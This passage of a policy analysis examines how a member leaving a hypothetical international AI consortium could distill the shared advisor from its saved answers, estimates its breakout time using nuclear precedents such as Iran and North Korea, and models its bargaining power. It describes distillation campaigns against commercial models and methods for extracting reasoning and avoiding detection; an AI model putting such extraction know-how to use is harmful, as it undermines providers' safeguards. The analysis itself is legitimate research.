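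2. The student assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in the answer.
3. The training software checks which token the teacher actually wrote, and adjusts the student's weights slightly to make that token more likely.
4. The student moves on to the next token, and continues through the whole archive, usually several times.
5. M's engineers test the student on questions that are not in the archive.

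Suppose the advisor's answer continues with the word "cool", and the student gives that word a probability of 10%. Training adjusts the student to reduce a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of that probability, here −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. If the adjustment raises the probability to 50%, the penalty falls to about 0.7. It also changes how the student answers similar questions, so the student can learn something about problems the archive doesn't cover.

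M would have only the advisor's text, whereas the advisor's operator could also see the probabilities behind each token. Lacking those probabilities may not be much of a disadvantage. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model on school mathematics, raising its score from 4.0% to 44.6%, and then used it to teach fresh copies of the original model. Copies that learned from the trained model's written solutions recovered 96% of the improvement, compared with 56% for copies that saw all of its probabilities for the wording of the questions but no solutions.

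### The campaigns reported in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its model Claude without permission, using more than 16 million exchanges. It said the companies had concentrated on a few abilities, such as writing software, using tools and reasoning through tasks with many steps.

The numbers grew during the year. Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had run nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April. In September Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, in The Next Web, gives that report's figure for Moonshot AI, and *Chinese military researchers and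 tech giants caught using Claude*, in Tom's Hardware, gives its figure for Alibaba.

| Who collected the answers | Exchanges | Size compared with M's archive |
|---|---|---|
| Member M, over three years | 100,000 | |
| DeepSeek, reported in February | Over 150,000 | 1.5 times |
| Moonshot AI, reported in February | Over 3.4 million | 34 times |
| MiniMax, reported in February | Over 13 million | 130 times |
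| Moonshot AI, May to July | Over 23 million | 230 times |
| Alibaba, reported in September | 151 million | About 1,500 times |

Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made broader accusations in a joint advisory that month. They name six companies and call distillation the core of their development strategy. They also claim that it significantly shortened the companies' development times and lowered their costs, but give no measurement of either effect. Some details are hard to reconcile. For example, the advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after R1, so it could only have contributed to later versions.

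The Next Web reports that the Chinese government rejected the American claims. Alibaba had not responded to the June accusation when the Chinese newspaper Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common industry technique and attributed the accusations to American anxiety about losing technological dominance. A memo from Fudan University in Shanghai notes that Anthropic's February announcement also argued for restricting chip exports to China. Fortune (2026) discussed the accusations alongside Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors who had accused it of downloading their books in bulk to train its models.

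These replies mostly concern Anthropic's motives and whether its complaint is fair. M would have received its answers lawfully, so it would care more about whether the answers could improve a model. The campaigns are weak evidence of that, because the accused companies also had their own base models, engineers and chips, and nobody outside them can tell how much of their progress came from Claude. Some of the exchanges may not have been training material, because Anthropic also accused Moonshot of passing its customers' requests to Claude and presenting the replies as its own model's work.

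### Bare answers and displayed reasoning

Experiments can isolate the effect of the answers. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on material from three commercial models. In one version they used only questions and final answers, and in the others they added reasoning from one of the commercial models.

| Test | Before training | Questions and answers only | With reasoning |
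|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.76% | 3.43% | 52–55% |
| Harder competition mathematics | 1.01% | 11.25% | 12–16% |

Reasoning raised scores greatly on the school problems. Some of that rise may have come from learning the answer format the test required, since a score below 1% is suspiciously low for a model that can read and write. On the harder problems, reasoning added between one and five percentage points. A small student may be unable to learn from steps that are too difficult for it, which would matter a lot if the teacher were superhuman.

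Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, tested what happens when the teacher model's owner removes the reasoning from its answers. Student models trained on 10,000 full answers scored 67.8% on competition mathematics, while those trained on the same answers without the reasoning scored 31.4%. Jiang reports that the lower score was worse than the student model's score before distillation, and suggests that the bare answers taught it to skip steps.

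However, the procedure behind this result may have lost or garbled many of the answers. Cutting the working out of a finished answer should leave the final answer just as accurate, yet the teacher's own score on the mathematics test fell from 78.4% to 12.6% when Jiang removed the working. A student trained on garbled answers would do badly for that reason alone.

Removing the reasoning did not stop students from learning the teacher's programming ability. Students trained on code alone passed 93.9% of the programming problems, compared with 91.5% for students trained on code with explanations. Jiang's explanation is that a program already contains the logic of its solution. If M's archive included a lot of software, the consortium could hardly make it useless for training by deleting the comments.

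Other ways of spoiling the answers worked poorly. Thorough paraphrasing left the student's mathematics score at 69.4%, slightly higher than with the original answers. Replacing 30% of the answers with deliberately wrong ones left it at 66.6%. Allouah and colleagues tested a subtler method that steers the teacher away from the wording most useful to a student. It cut a student's score on school mathematics from about 57% to 34%, but a student trained with more weight on the most useful answers still reached 52%. The method also lowered the teacher's accuracy by about five points.

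A consortium could have its advisor give answers without explanations, but that would make the advisor much less useful to members. A ministry that asked why a vaccine plant was losing batches would want to know the reasons before it spent money on the remedy. M could also ask the advisor to explain an earlier answer. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek did something similar by having Claude write out the reasoning behind finished responses. A ban on such requests would also stop M's engineers from checking advice they were entitled to use.

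One possible compromise is to show a summary of the reasoning, as commercial providers already do. But Allouah and colleagues found that student models could learn from summaries too, and they cite other work in which a separate model reconstructed detailed reasoning from summaries and answers.

### Turning consultations into ability

M's archive would be a record of consultations rather than a set of exam questions with model answers. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) studied learning from consultations directly in *Communicative On-Policy Distillation*. They let a small student model ask a stronger model for help, in the student's own words, while it worked on tasks such as programming and designing web pages. The stronger model replied in text and took no other action, much like the shared advisor.

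When the student succeeded after asking for help, the researchers saved the whole attempt, including its questions, the replies, what it did next and the results. The student later tried the same task without help. For each token it wrote, the training software calculated how likely the same model would have been to write it after reading the saved attempt. The software then raised the student's probability of writing the tokens that the saved attempt made more likely and lowered it for the others.

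| Student | Score with the adviser | Score alone |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.1 | 45.3 |
| Trained with the adviser, but without the distillation step | 62.4 | 47.5 |
| Trained with the adviser and the distillation step | 61.4 | 59.8 |

The student that skipped the distillation step did well on tasks while it had an adviser but lost most of the improvement once the adviser was removed. Working alone, it scored lower than a student trained by another method, which scored 54.2 without ever having had an adviser. Consulting a better model without distillation therefore did little to improve what the student could do alone.

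The researchers also deleted the adviser's replies from the saved attempts but kept the student's actions and their results. The final score fell only from 59.8 to 56.9. When they inserted replies from a different task instead, it fell to 54.6. Much of the value was in the record of what had worked, although the adviser's replies had presumably shaped those actions.

This suggests that M should save more than the advisor's text. Its training material would be much better if its engineers also recorded what they did with each answer and whether it succeeded. The method also needs tasks that the student can attempt repeatedly and that have a clear test of success. M could set up such tasks fairly cheaply for software, but it could not let a model run a vaccine plant thousands of times to see which batches failed.

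### How close students have come to their teachers

None of these experiments shows a student matching a much stronger teacher in every ability. The results vary widely from one ability to another, even within the same study.

| Study | Ability | Student before | Student after | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | School mathematics | 4% | About 43% | 45% |
| Allouah and colleagues | School mathematics | 1% | 57% | 87% |
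| Allouah and colleagues | Competition mathematics | 1% | 15% | 62% |
| Jiang | Competition mathematics | Not given | 68% | 78% |
| Luo and colleagues | Visual design | 36 | 48 | 50 |
| Luo and colleagues | Programming | 27 | 37 | 78 |

The closest match, in the study by Nie and colleagues, came under unusually easy conditions. The student and teacher had started as the same model, and the student only had to learn the one skill its teacher had gained since. Jiang's teacher had only about twice as many parameters (weights) as the student and came from the same family of models. Jiang also does not report the student's score before training, so it is unclear how much of the 68% came from the teacher.

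Earlier projects made stronger claims. Jiang recounts that the makers of Vicuna, a small model trained on 70,000 conversations with ChatGPT, described it as having 90% of ChatGPT's quality. They were describing the general quality of its replies, and an overall impression can mislead. Luo and colleagues' student produced web pages nearly as good as its adviser's but completed fewer than half as many programming tasks.

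All of these students were small, with at most nine billion parameters. A much larger student might learn more, and the campaigns against American companies presumably involved larger ones. But even the agencies, which have an incentive to emphasise the threat, claim in their advisory only that distillation made development faster and cheaper.

### What M could train from 100,000 answers

M's archive would be much smaller than most of the reported campaigns. Moonshot would collect 100,000 exchanges in less than half a day at the rate The Next Web reports. At its usual pace of 90 questions a day, M would need about 390 years to collect as many answers as MiniMax. A limit on the number of questions could therefore prevent a campaign of that size without disrupting a member's ordinary work.

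But 100,000 answers would be plenty by the standards of the experiments. It is ten times the number Jiang used, and about twenty times what Allouah and colleagues used for each kind of mathematics. The answers would also be long, totalling 100 million words, or roughly 130 million tokens, though the American agencies put the combined total for six companies in the billions of tokens.

The breadth of M's questions could be a bigger limitation than their number. If M had divided them evenly among 50 subjects, it would have 2,000 answers on each, fewer than the 3,000 mathematics problems in Jiang's training set. A subject such as vaccine production also covers a wider range of problems than a mathematics test. M would do better in any field where it had asked thousands of similar questions, so it might train a model that is useful for chip factory maintenance but has learned almost nothing about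 fisheries.

M could deliberately narrow its questions before leaving, but its partners might notice. According to Anthropic, large numbers of repetitive questions about a few valuable abilities distinguish distillation from normal use. A ministry's questions would look different because most would start from actual problems.

M's results would also depend on its base model, which it could probably download instead of training one from scratch. In the study by Luo and colleagues, a student model with nine billion parameters scored slightly higher after training than one with four billion (61.3 compared with 59.8), but it gained only half as much because it had started from a higher score. With a strong base model, M might therefore get a good replacement for routine work even if the archive contributed little. The advisor's answers to the hardest questions would be the most valuable to M,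 and perhaps the most difficult for any available student model to learn from.

Computing power would be a minor obstacle to the training itself. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. If M's base model had a trillion parameters and went through the archive three times, training would take about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations. Forethought's draft treaty would let a non-member in good standing use up to 10<sup>27</sup> without permission, more than 400,000 times as many. M would therefore stay far below the limit, unless the rule also counted the computing somebody else had used to train the base model. Practising on thousands of tasks, as Luo and colleagues' student model did, would take more computing, and so would running the finished model for a whole government.

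M's student could also learn only from the version of the advisor that existed when M left. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. M would have no live access, so it could not switch to newer versions as its former partners kept improving the advisor.

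## Breakout time: how long a leaver needs to stand alone

A model trained on Member M's archive would fall further behind the shared advisor with every improvement the consortium made. To do without the consortium permanently, M would need its own computers and people who could train new models on them. Both would affect its breakout time, which is the time from M's decision to build its own system until that system reaches a stated level of capability.

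M could decide to leave and prepare secretly while it was still a member. JINSA, an American policy group, distinguishes a nuclear breakout, at sites the state has declared to inspectors, from a "sneakout" at a secret site. M could similarly hire engineers, order chips under an innocent pretext and ask the advisor relevant questions before announcing its withdrawal. Its partners would then notice only the last part of this work, so they would have less warning than M's full breakout time.

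### The level M has to reach

A breakout time is only meaningful for a stated target. M might aim to match the advisor as it was on the day M left, or as it is when M catches up. The second would take longer, because the consortium would keep improving the advisor.

Suppose that on the day M leaves, the best model it can get is as good as the advisor was 24 months earlier, and the consortium keeps improving the advisor at the same pace. If M progresses twice as fast, perhaps by copying what others have shown to work, it reaches the advisor's exit-day level in 12 months. By then the advisor is 12 months further on and still improving, so M needs another 12 months to catch up.

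| M's pace compared with the consortium's | Months to match the exit-day advisor | Months to match the current advisor |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 24 | Never |
| 1.5 times | 16 | 48 |
| Twice | 12 | 24 |
| Three times | 8 | 12 |

If a leaver starts *g* months behind the consortium and progresses at *r* times the consortium's pace, it would reach the consortium's exit-day level in *g*/*r* months. It would catch up with the consortium, which keeps advancing, in *g*/(*r* − 1) months if *r* is greater than 1. M's archive would help mainly with reaching the exit-day level.

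M's starting point also matters. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) describes a country's underlying capacity to build nuclear weapons as a spectrum of technologies and skills. A country near the bottom might have a uranium mine and a research reactor, while one near the top might have large enrichment plants, experts in the right explosives and suitable missiles. M's position on a similar spectrum for AI would depend on its chips and engineers as well as its archive.

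### How much warning the planners of 1946 expected

An early plan for international control of nuclear energy raised the same problem. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) advised the US government to support an international Atomic Development Authority that would own all dangerous nuclear plants. Every plant would have to be located in some country, so the report considered what would happen if that country seized it.

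The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report estimated that a country that seized the nuclear plants on its territory would need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect a war significantly. This estimate assumed that stockpiles would be small and the plants hard to convert to military use. The report expected UN guards to offer little more than token resistance. Its main protection was to spread the plants among countries, so that a seizure would not leave the others at a disadvantage.

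*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also called for warning signs that nobody could dispute. It would treat any country's opening of its own uranium mine as a "red light", whatever the country meant to do with the uranium. A consortium would find it harder to draw such a line for computers, because ordinary businesses buy AI chips too. It could limit the size of a data centre or a training run, but it would then have to measure them.

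If a host member seized an AI data centre, its partners might have much less than a year's warning. A country that seizes a nuclear plant still needs time to produce a usable arsenal, but a host that seized a data centre with the advisor's decrypted weights in memory could be putting questions to the advisor the same afternoon. Spreading the computers among several countries would let the other members keep an advisor of their own, but would not slow the host down.

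The planners also considered how much sooner a rival would have the bomb if the United States shared its theoretical knowledge. According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, that knowledge could help a rival rule out unworkable approaches, settle parts of the design and work on several steps at once. M's archive could help M in all three ways. The planners thought sharing the knowledge might save a rival a year or so, or no significant time, depending on what the rival already knew and planned. Either way, the rival would still need a major programme lasting many years.

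The planners reported a general view that America's nuclear monopoly would be much weaker in five to twenty years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb after three years, with help from documents from Klaus Fuchs that the planners did not know it had. M's partners could similarly overestimate how long M would need to stand alone if they did not know what M had copied.

### The one-year estimate for Iran

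Breakout time became a well-known measure during the talks on Iran's nuclear programme. The 2015 agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), limited Iran's uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. In a fact sheet that April, the White House defined Iran's breakout timeline as the time it would need to acquire enough fissile material for one weapon. The White House estimated that time at two to three months and said the deal would extend it to at least a year, for at least ten years.

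In general terms, the calculation divides the enrichment work that remains by the work Iran's centrifuges can do each month. Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) lists the main inputs:

- the type, efficiency and arrangement of the centrifuges
- the amount of uranium in stock and how far Iran has already enriched it
- how quickly Iran could rearrange its centrifuges or install more, and how many would break
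- the amount of material needed for one bomb, usually taken as 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, plus an allowance for waste

The existing stock strongly affects breakout time, because enriching uranium to 20% takes about nine-tenths of the effort needed to reach the 90% typical of weapons. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran to 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 3.67%. It also cut the number of centrifuges enriching uranium from more than 10,000 to 5,060.

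Iran would also have had to turn the material into a weapon. American intelligence agencies allowed a year for this and assumed that Iran could do it while enriching the uranium, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). The total was therefore about one year rather than two. This was a fast case, because some of the work, such as shaping the bomb's core, could not start until Iran had the enriched uranium.

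By March 2022 Iran had better centrifuges and a larger uranium stock, and the American estimate of the time it needed to produce the material for a weapon had fallen to as little as a week. A State Department official still estimated that building the weapon itself would take about a year. Because that work now took longest, much faster enrichment did little to shorten the whole project. In 2023 General Mark Milley, then the most senior American military officer, gave a shorter estimate of several months but did not explain his assumptions.

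### What critics said the estimate left out

FPRI (2015), an American research institute, objected that the one-year figure assumed Iran would start up no more centrifuges after expelling inspectors. It wanted most of the surplus centrifuges dismantled. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* answers this kind of objection by noting that Iran would have had to install about 13,000 centrifuges, more than it had managed in two years of rapid expansion. Inspectors would almost certainly have noticed.

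The estimate also counted only the sites Iran had declared, although the US government had thought Iran more likely to use secret ones. Iran would need much longer if it used only secret sites, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). The Carnegie Endowment thought inspectors would probably catch such an attempt even if Iran kept them out for 24 days, because traces of nuclear material linger on surfaces.

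Crisis Group, which studies how to prevent conflicts, objected to basing the estimate on a single bomb. A country that wanted to test a bomb and still have one left would need twice the material, which would double the estimated time, and a small arsenal would take several times as long. This objection matters less for AI because M could run copies of a single trained model on as many suitable computers as it had.

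A year might also be too short for other governments to respond. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, says they need time both to detect a violation and to get Iran to comply again. Derasat's *The Iran Time Bomb*, a reprinted newspaper article, warns that the director of national intelligence could take months to become confident enough to present a case to the president.

A short breakout time does not show that a state has decided to build anything. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the following year. By June 2020, estimates of Iran's breakout time had fallen to between three and six months, but the State Department found no sign that Iran had decided to build a bomb.

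Iran's engineers had also learned to operate more advanced centrifuges, which limited what a new agreement could achieve. American officials expected a return to the old limits to give a breakout time of less than a year. CSIS's *Iran’s Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* warned that it might soon be impossible to restore the original one-year breakout time. This is good evidence that retained knowledge can shorten breakout time even after a state gives up equipment, although Iran would still have needed centrifuges to use what it had learned.

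### Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and began attacking the country again in February 2026. The first strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be operating. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. In the quarter before the IAEA board's November meeting, the only inspections were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

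Outsiders cannot calculate a reliable breakout time for Iran because they no longer know how many centrifuges it could use or whether it could reach its enriched uranium. The IAEA estimates that Iran has about 441 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. Iran's foreign minister said in March that the enriched uranium was under rubble and that Iran had no plan to recover it. American and Iranian officials have both said that enrichment has not resumed. In June, Iran reaffirmed in a memorandum with the United States that it would not acquire nuclear weapons.

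Iranian politicians have repeatedly discussed leaving the NPT. A parliamentary spokesman, Ebrahim Rezaei, wrote in March that membership "has had no benefit for us", according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*. In September another member of parliament proposed an urgent bill to withdraw. Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, who sits on the national security committee, said that senior officials had ruled this out and that he thought Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon, according to the Egyptian newspaper فيتو's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026).

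Iranian MPs were still debating a possible change in nuclear doctrine and exit from the NPT in November (Euronews, 2026, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*). On 23 November, the Russian magazine Profile reported a lawmaker as saying that withdrawal bills were in parliament's legislative system and that members were willing to pass them (Церковный, 2026, *Парламент Ирана готов срочно оформить выход страны из Договора о нераспространении*), but parliament had not yet done so.

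If Iran announced its withdrawal, the three months' notice would give Israel and the United States time to reassess its intentions and might increase the risk of another attack, according to DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026). Ardestani's preferred order, obtaining a weapon before withdrawing, would avoid that exposure. M would have a similar reason to prepare before giving notice, even if it feared only an early loss of access.

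### A simple model for AI

The Iran estimate used the longer of two tasks that could go on at the same time. M could likewise obtain computers while its staff learned how to build an advanced model. It would need both before it could train one, so the training time comes afterward:

Breakout time = the longer of (time to get computers, time to gain know-how) + training time

Suppose M needs 12 months to get computers, nine months to gain the know-how and four months to train the model. It can gain the know-how while it waits for the computers, so it finishes after 16 months. If its archive and returning engineers cut the know-how time to three months, M still finishes after 16 months, because the computers arrive no sooner.

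| M's position | Computers | Know-how | Training | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No computers, little retained knowledge | 12 months | 9 months | 4 months | 16 months |
| No computers, useful retained knowledge | 12 months | 3 months | 4 months | 16 months |
| Computers ready, little retained knowledge | 0 | 9 months | 4 months | 13 months |
| Computers ready, useful retained knowledge | 0 | 3 months | 4 months | 7 months |

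In this model, retained knowledge shortens breakout only where know-how is the bottleneck. A six-month head start saves the full six months for a member that already has computers, but no time for a member without them. A member that could get computers in six months would save three months, finishing in 10 instead of 13.

The model leaves out some ways in which knowledge could save time. If M's first training run failed, starting again would take another four months, and experienced engineers might prevent that failure. They might also know how to get the same result with fewer chips, so M would have less equipment to wait for. Similarly, Iran's engineers could have enriched uranium faster with better centrifuges.

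However, engineers learn partly by running experiments, and M's engineers could not run large ones until the computers arrived. Some of the nine months of learning might therefore have to come after the 12-month wait. In that case, the archive would be more valuable than the table indicates if it could replace those experiments.

### Replacing the invented numbers

Evidence from 2026 gives a rough range for how long M would need to get computers. Finke cites the four-month building record behind the proposed notice period, and also cites Epoch AI, a research group, which puts the fastest planned construction time for a one-gigawatt frontier data centre at 12 months. If M built in four months, breakout would take 13 months without useful retained knowledge and eight with it. If M built in 12 months, breakout would take 16 months with or without that knowledge.

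These are record times, and M might take much longer to find the money, electricity and chips. It could start sooner by renting computers, but its former partners might be able to stop that too, especially if they included the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing capacity.

Chips could be the hardest part to obtain. Under Forethought's draft treaty, M would lose its right to buy frontier chips when it left, and no archive could replace them if suppliers refused to sell. Even a large country with its own chip industry can struggle to overcome the shortage. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia.

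There is less evidence on how long it takes to gain know-how. Finke cites an estimate that leading American models are around seven months ahead of China's. Chinese developers already had experienced engineers and working data centres, so this estimate is weak evidence of how long M would take starting without them.

M could also wait for openly released models to catch up. If the advisor were seven months ahead of the best of them, M could download a model about as good as the exit-day advisor seven months after leaving, instead of taking 16 months to build one. It would need only enough computers to run the model. But this option depends on somebody continuing to release such models, and M would stay about seven months behind the consortium. The wait could also be much longer, because a consortium that pooled the best researchers and chips might have a far larger lead.

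M would also benefit from falling costs. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI (September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate it would fall about 30-fold in 16 months (13<sup>16/12</sup>). If running a model as good as the exit-day advisor cost $60 million a year when M left, it might cost $2 million a year by the time M was ready.

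One of Epoch AI's examples is the cost per question of scoring 75% on a science test, so the estimate is a better guide to the cost of running a model than of training one. The fall in costs also helps M only with the exit-day target, because the consortium would benefit from it too and could spend the savings on a better advisor.

### How much warning M's partners would have

Most of a 16-month breakout could fit within a long notice period. If the treaty required 12 months' notice and M began work four months before giving it, M's own system would be ready on the day its membership ended. M could have consulted the advisor throughout, unless the consortium had reduced M's access early. With the four months' notice that Finke recommends, M would have to work in secret for 12 months before giving notice, rather than four, to be ready by the day it left.

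M's partners would have little chance of seeing its engineers reread old answers. They would be most likely to notice the data centre, because it needs land, a large electricity supply and deliveries of chips, but M might present it as an ordinary commercial project. If the partners realised its purpose only when training began, they would have four months left. Taking three of those months to agree on what they had found would leave them one month to act.

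## The threat to leave as bargaining power

If Member M's partners believe it could stand alone within 16 months, they may offer it better terms to stay. M could therefore gain from its retained knowledge without leaving.

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people disappointed by an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. *Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) applies this idea to states. A dissatisfied member usually begins with voice, through debates, votes and private deals. If that fails, it may threaten to leave, so that the other members have to decide whether losing it would be worse than giving way.

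In an organisation like Forethought's, M's 2% of the votes would rarely change a result, so a threat to leave might be its best way of getting lower fees or faster answers. The threat's value depends on M's outside option, which is what it would have without a deal.

### How an outside option changes the split

Suppose M and its eight partners together create benefits worth 100 a year. Without M, the others would have 60, and M alone would have 10, so staying together adds 30. If the two sides split that gain equally, M gets 10 plus 15, or 25, and the others get 75.

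Now suppose that M's archive and returning engineers raise its outside option to 25. Staying together adds only 15, so M gets 25 plus half of that, or 32.5. M contributes no more than before, so the extra 7.5 comes entirely from its partners. If M's outside option reached 40, the two sides would have 100 between them even if they separated, so staying together would add nothing.

| M's position | M alone | The others alone | Gain from staying together | M's share | The others' share |
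|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little retained knowledge | 10 | 60 | 30 | 25 | 75 |
| Useful retained knowledge | 25 | 60 | 15 | 32.5 | 67.5 |
| Enough to match the gain from staying | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Little retained knowledge, but M hosts computers the others need | 10 | 40 | 50 | 35 | 65 |

In general, M's share is half of (*V* + *m* − *r*), where *V* is the joint total, *m* is what M would have alone and *r* is what the others would have without it. M's share rises by half a point for each point it adds to its own outside option and for each point the others would lose if it left. The second effect is why the host member in the last row does well despite having little retained knowledge. M's partners therefore have a reason to limit the knowledge it retains even if they are sure it will stay.

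This equal split is a simple case of the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. It relies on several assumptions:

- Both sides know what each would have alone.
- They are equally patient and equally willing to risk a breakdown.
- They can transfer benefits between them, for example by changing M's fees.
- M's eight partners bargain as one.
- If the talks fail, M leaves.

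M's partners could easily misjudge its outside option, since they cannot see how useful its archive would be without the advisor. M might exaggerate the archive's usefulness or sincerely overestimate it. The eight governments might also disagree about who should pay to keep M.

The last assumption matters most, because M could fail to get better terms and still remain a member. In some models of bargaining, the option to leave affects the deal only if leaving is better than what a party would otherwise get. In a simple version, neither side receives anything until they agree, and two equally patient sides would normally split the 100 in half. The others could get 60 alone, so they would refuse 50 and M would get 40. This would be true whether M could get 10 or 25 by leaving, so retained knowledge would not improve its terms. Retained knowledge helps M in the equal-split example only because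 a failure to agree there ends M's membership.

### When a partner has learned what it came for

Research on joint ventures gives a reason to expect M's bargaining power to grow over time. Companies often form these ventures to learn from each other, and the management scholar Gary Hamel described some alliances as races to learn. The company that learns faster can soon do without its partner, while the partner still needs it.

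Inkpen and Beamish (1997), in *Knowledge, bargaining power, and the instability of international joint ventures*, link the instability of such ventures to shifts in bargaining power. They define instability as a major change in the relationship that at least one partner considers unplanned and premature. For example, a foreign manufacturer might partner with a local firm to learn how to sell in its country. Once the manufacturer knows the market, it can demand a larger share of the profits or end the venture. The article proposes a theory of why this happens, so it is not evidence of how often it would happen among states.

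The shared advisor fits this pattern only partly, because M cannot finish learning from an advisor that keeps improving, as the manufacturer more or less can with a market. A fourth year of membership would increase M's archive by a third, to about 133,000 answers. If M left at the end of that year, it would still lose the next year's answers, which might be better than any it had received before.

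Suppose that over three years M's outside option rises from 10 to 25. Over the same period, improvements to the advisor raise the joint total from 100 to 160 and raise what the others would have without M from 60 to 100. Staying together now adds 35, compared with 30 at the start. M's share rises to 42.5, so M has a stronger bargaining position and also more to lose by leaving.

The race would end differently if M had joined for one purpose, such as designing a chip factory, and already had the design. The gain from staying could also shrink if the advisor stopped improving or openly released models caught up with it. M could then suddenly want much better terms from partners that had served it for years.

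M's partners would also be learning, because M's 40 engineers would train colleagues who might eventually be able to do the same work. If that raised what the others would have without M from 60 to 70, M's share would fall from 25 to 20. A member that mainly contributed skilled people would therefore be wise to settle its terms early.

### What North Korea's notice won

North Korea is the best-known example of a state that gave notice of leaving a treaty and obtained concessions while it stayed. When it suspended its withdrawal from the NPT in June 1993, it and the United States issued a joint statement that included assurances against the threat or use of force. The Agreed Framework of October 1994 promised North Korea two power reactors, with a combined capacity of about 2,000 megawatts and a target date of 2003, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready.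 The two governments also agreed to move towards normal political and economic relations.

In return, North Korea agreed to freeze and eventually dismantle its own reactors and plutonium plant, and to remain in the NPT. It received oil until late 2002 but never a working reactor. Builders poured the first concrete for one in August 2002, but the US-led organisation in charge suspended work at the end of 2003, after the agreement had broken down, and cancelled the project in 2006.

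The withdrawal notice helped North Korea obtain direct talks with the United States, but it probably did not win the reactors by itself. By October 1994 North Korea had also unloaded the fuel from its reactor, and the main thing it offered in exchange was a freeze on its plutonium production. It also took a serious risk, since American officials considered bombing Yongbyon in June 1994.

M would find it harder to win concessions by offering a similar freeze, because its partners could not check whether its engineers were still using the archive. It could offer not to build a large data centre, but its partners would have little reason to offer anything in return if M had no realistic prospect of building one.

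### Threats to build a rival or withhold chips

During the talks that founded Intelsat in the early 1960s, European governments considered threatening to set up a rival satellite system, according to Forethought's history of the organisation. They realised that European technology was not good enough, and decided to get the best deal they could from the United States instead. They were not yet members, so this would have been a threat not to join. Britain's later talk of building its own alternative to Galileo was more plausible, but it still did not persuade the EU to accept Britain's terms.

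The Europeans improved their position by negotiating as a bloc. The interim agreement of 1964 gave the United States about 60% of the votes but required another 12.5% for fourteen kinds of important decision, so the United States needed some European support. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5%, so the United States and these three could then overrule the Europeans. M's partners could use the same tactic against M by offering another small member better terms in exchange for its vote.

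The interim agreement also required the members to negotiate permanent terms later, by which time everyone expected the American lead in technology to have shrunk. Those terms took effect in 1973, capped the American share of the votes at 40% and included a procedure for setting up separate systems. In the interim, members had free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data. It is unclear how much this data contributed to Europe's stronger position, because Europe was also doing its own space research. A state with poor alternatives to membership may gain more from a fixed date for renegotiation than from an early threat to leave.

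States that supply chips or chipmaking equipment could make a stronger threat. Forethought suggests several threats that they could use to persuade the United States to join an international project:

- refuse to sell it chips or the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that make the most advanced ones
- supply China instead
- ban their citizens from working on AI projects based in the United States
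- close their markets to American AI products
- build a competing AI programme

Forethought accepts that many of these threats seem unlikely now, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe AGI is near. It adds that the threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would still control most of what the project did.

Once the project existed, a supplier could use the same threats to make its departure more harmful to the other members. The Netherlands, for example, is one of Forethought's proposed founders and home to ASML, the company that makes the lithography machines. Its bargaining power would come from the harm it could do to the others' outside option, as with the host member in the table. That power could fade, as Forethought's history of Intelsat notes that the United States might end its dependence on foreign suppliers if it built up its own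 industry or acquired enough chips. A supplier would also hurt its own companies by refusing to sell, so it might hesitate to carry out the threat even while its bargaining power was strong.

### How often states leave, and what they gain

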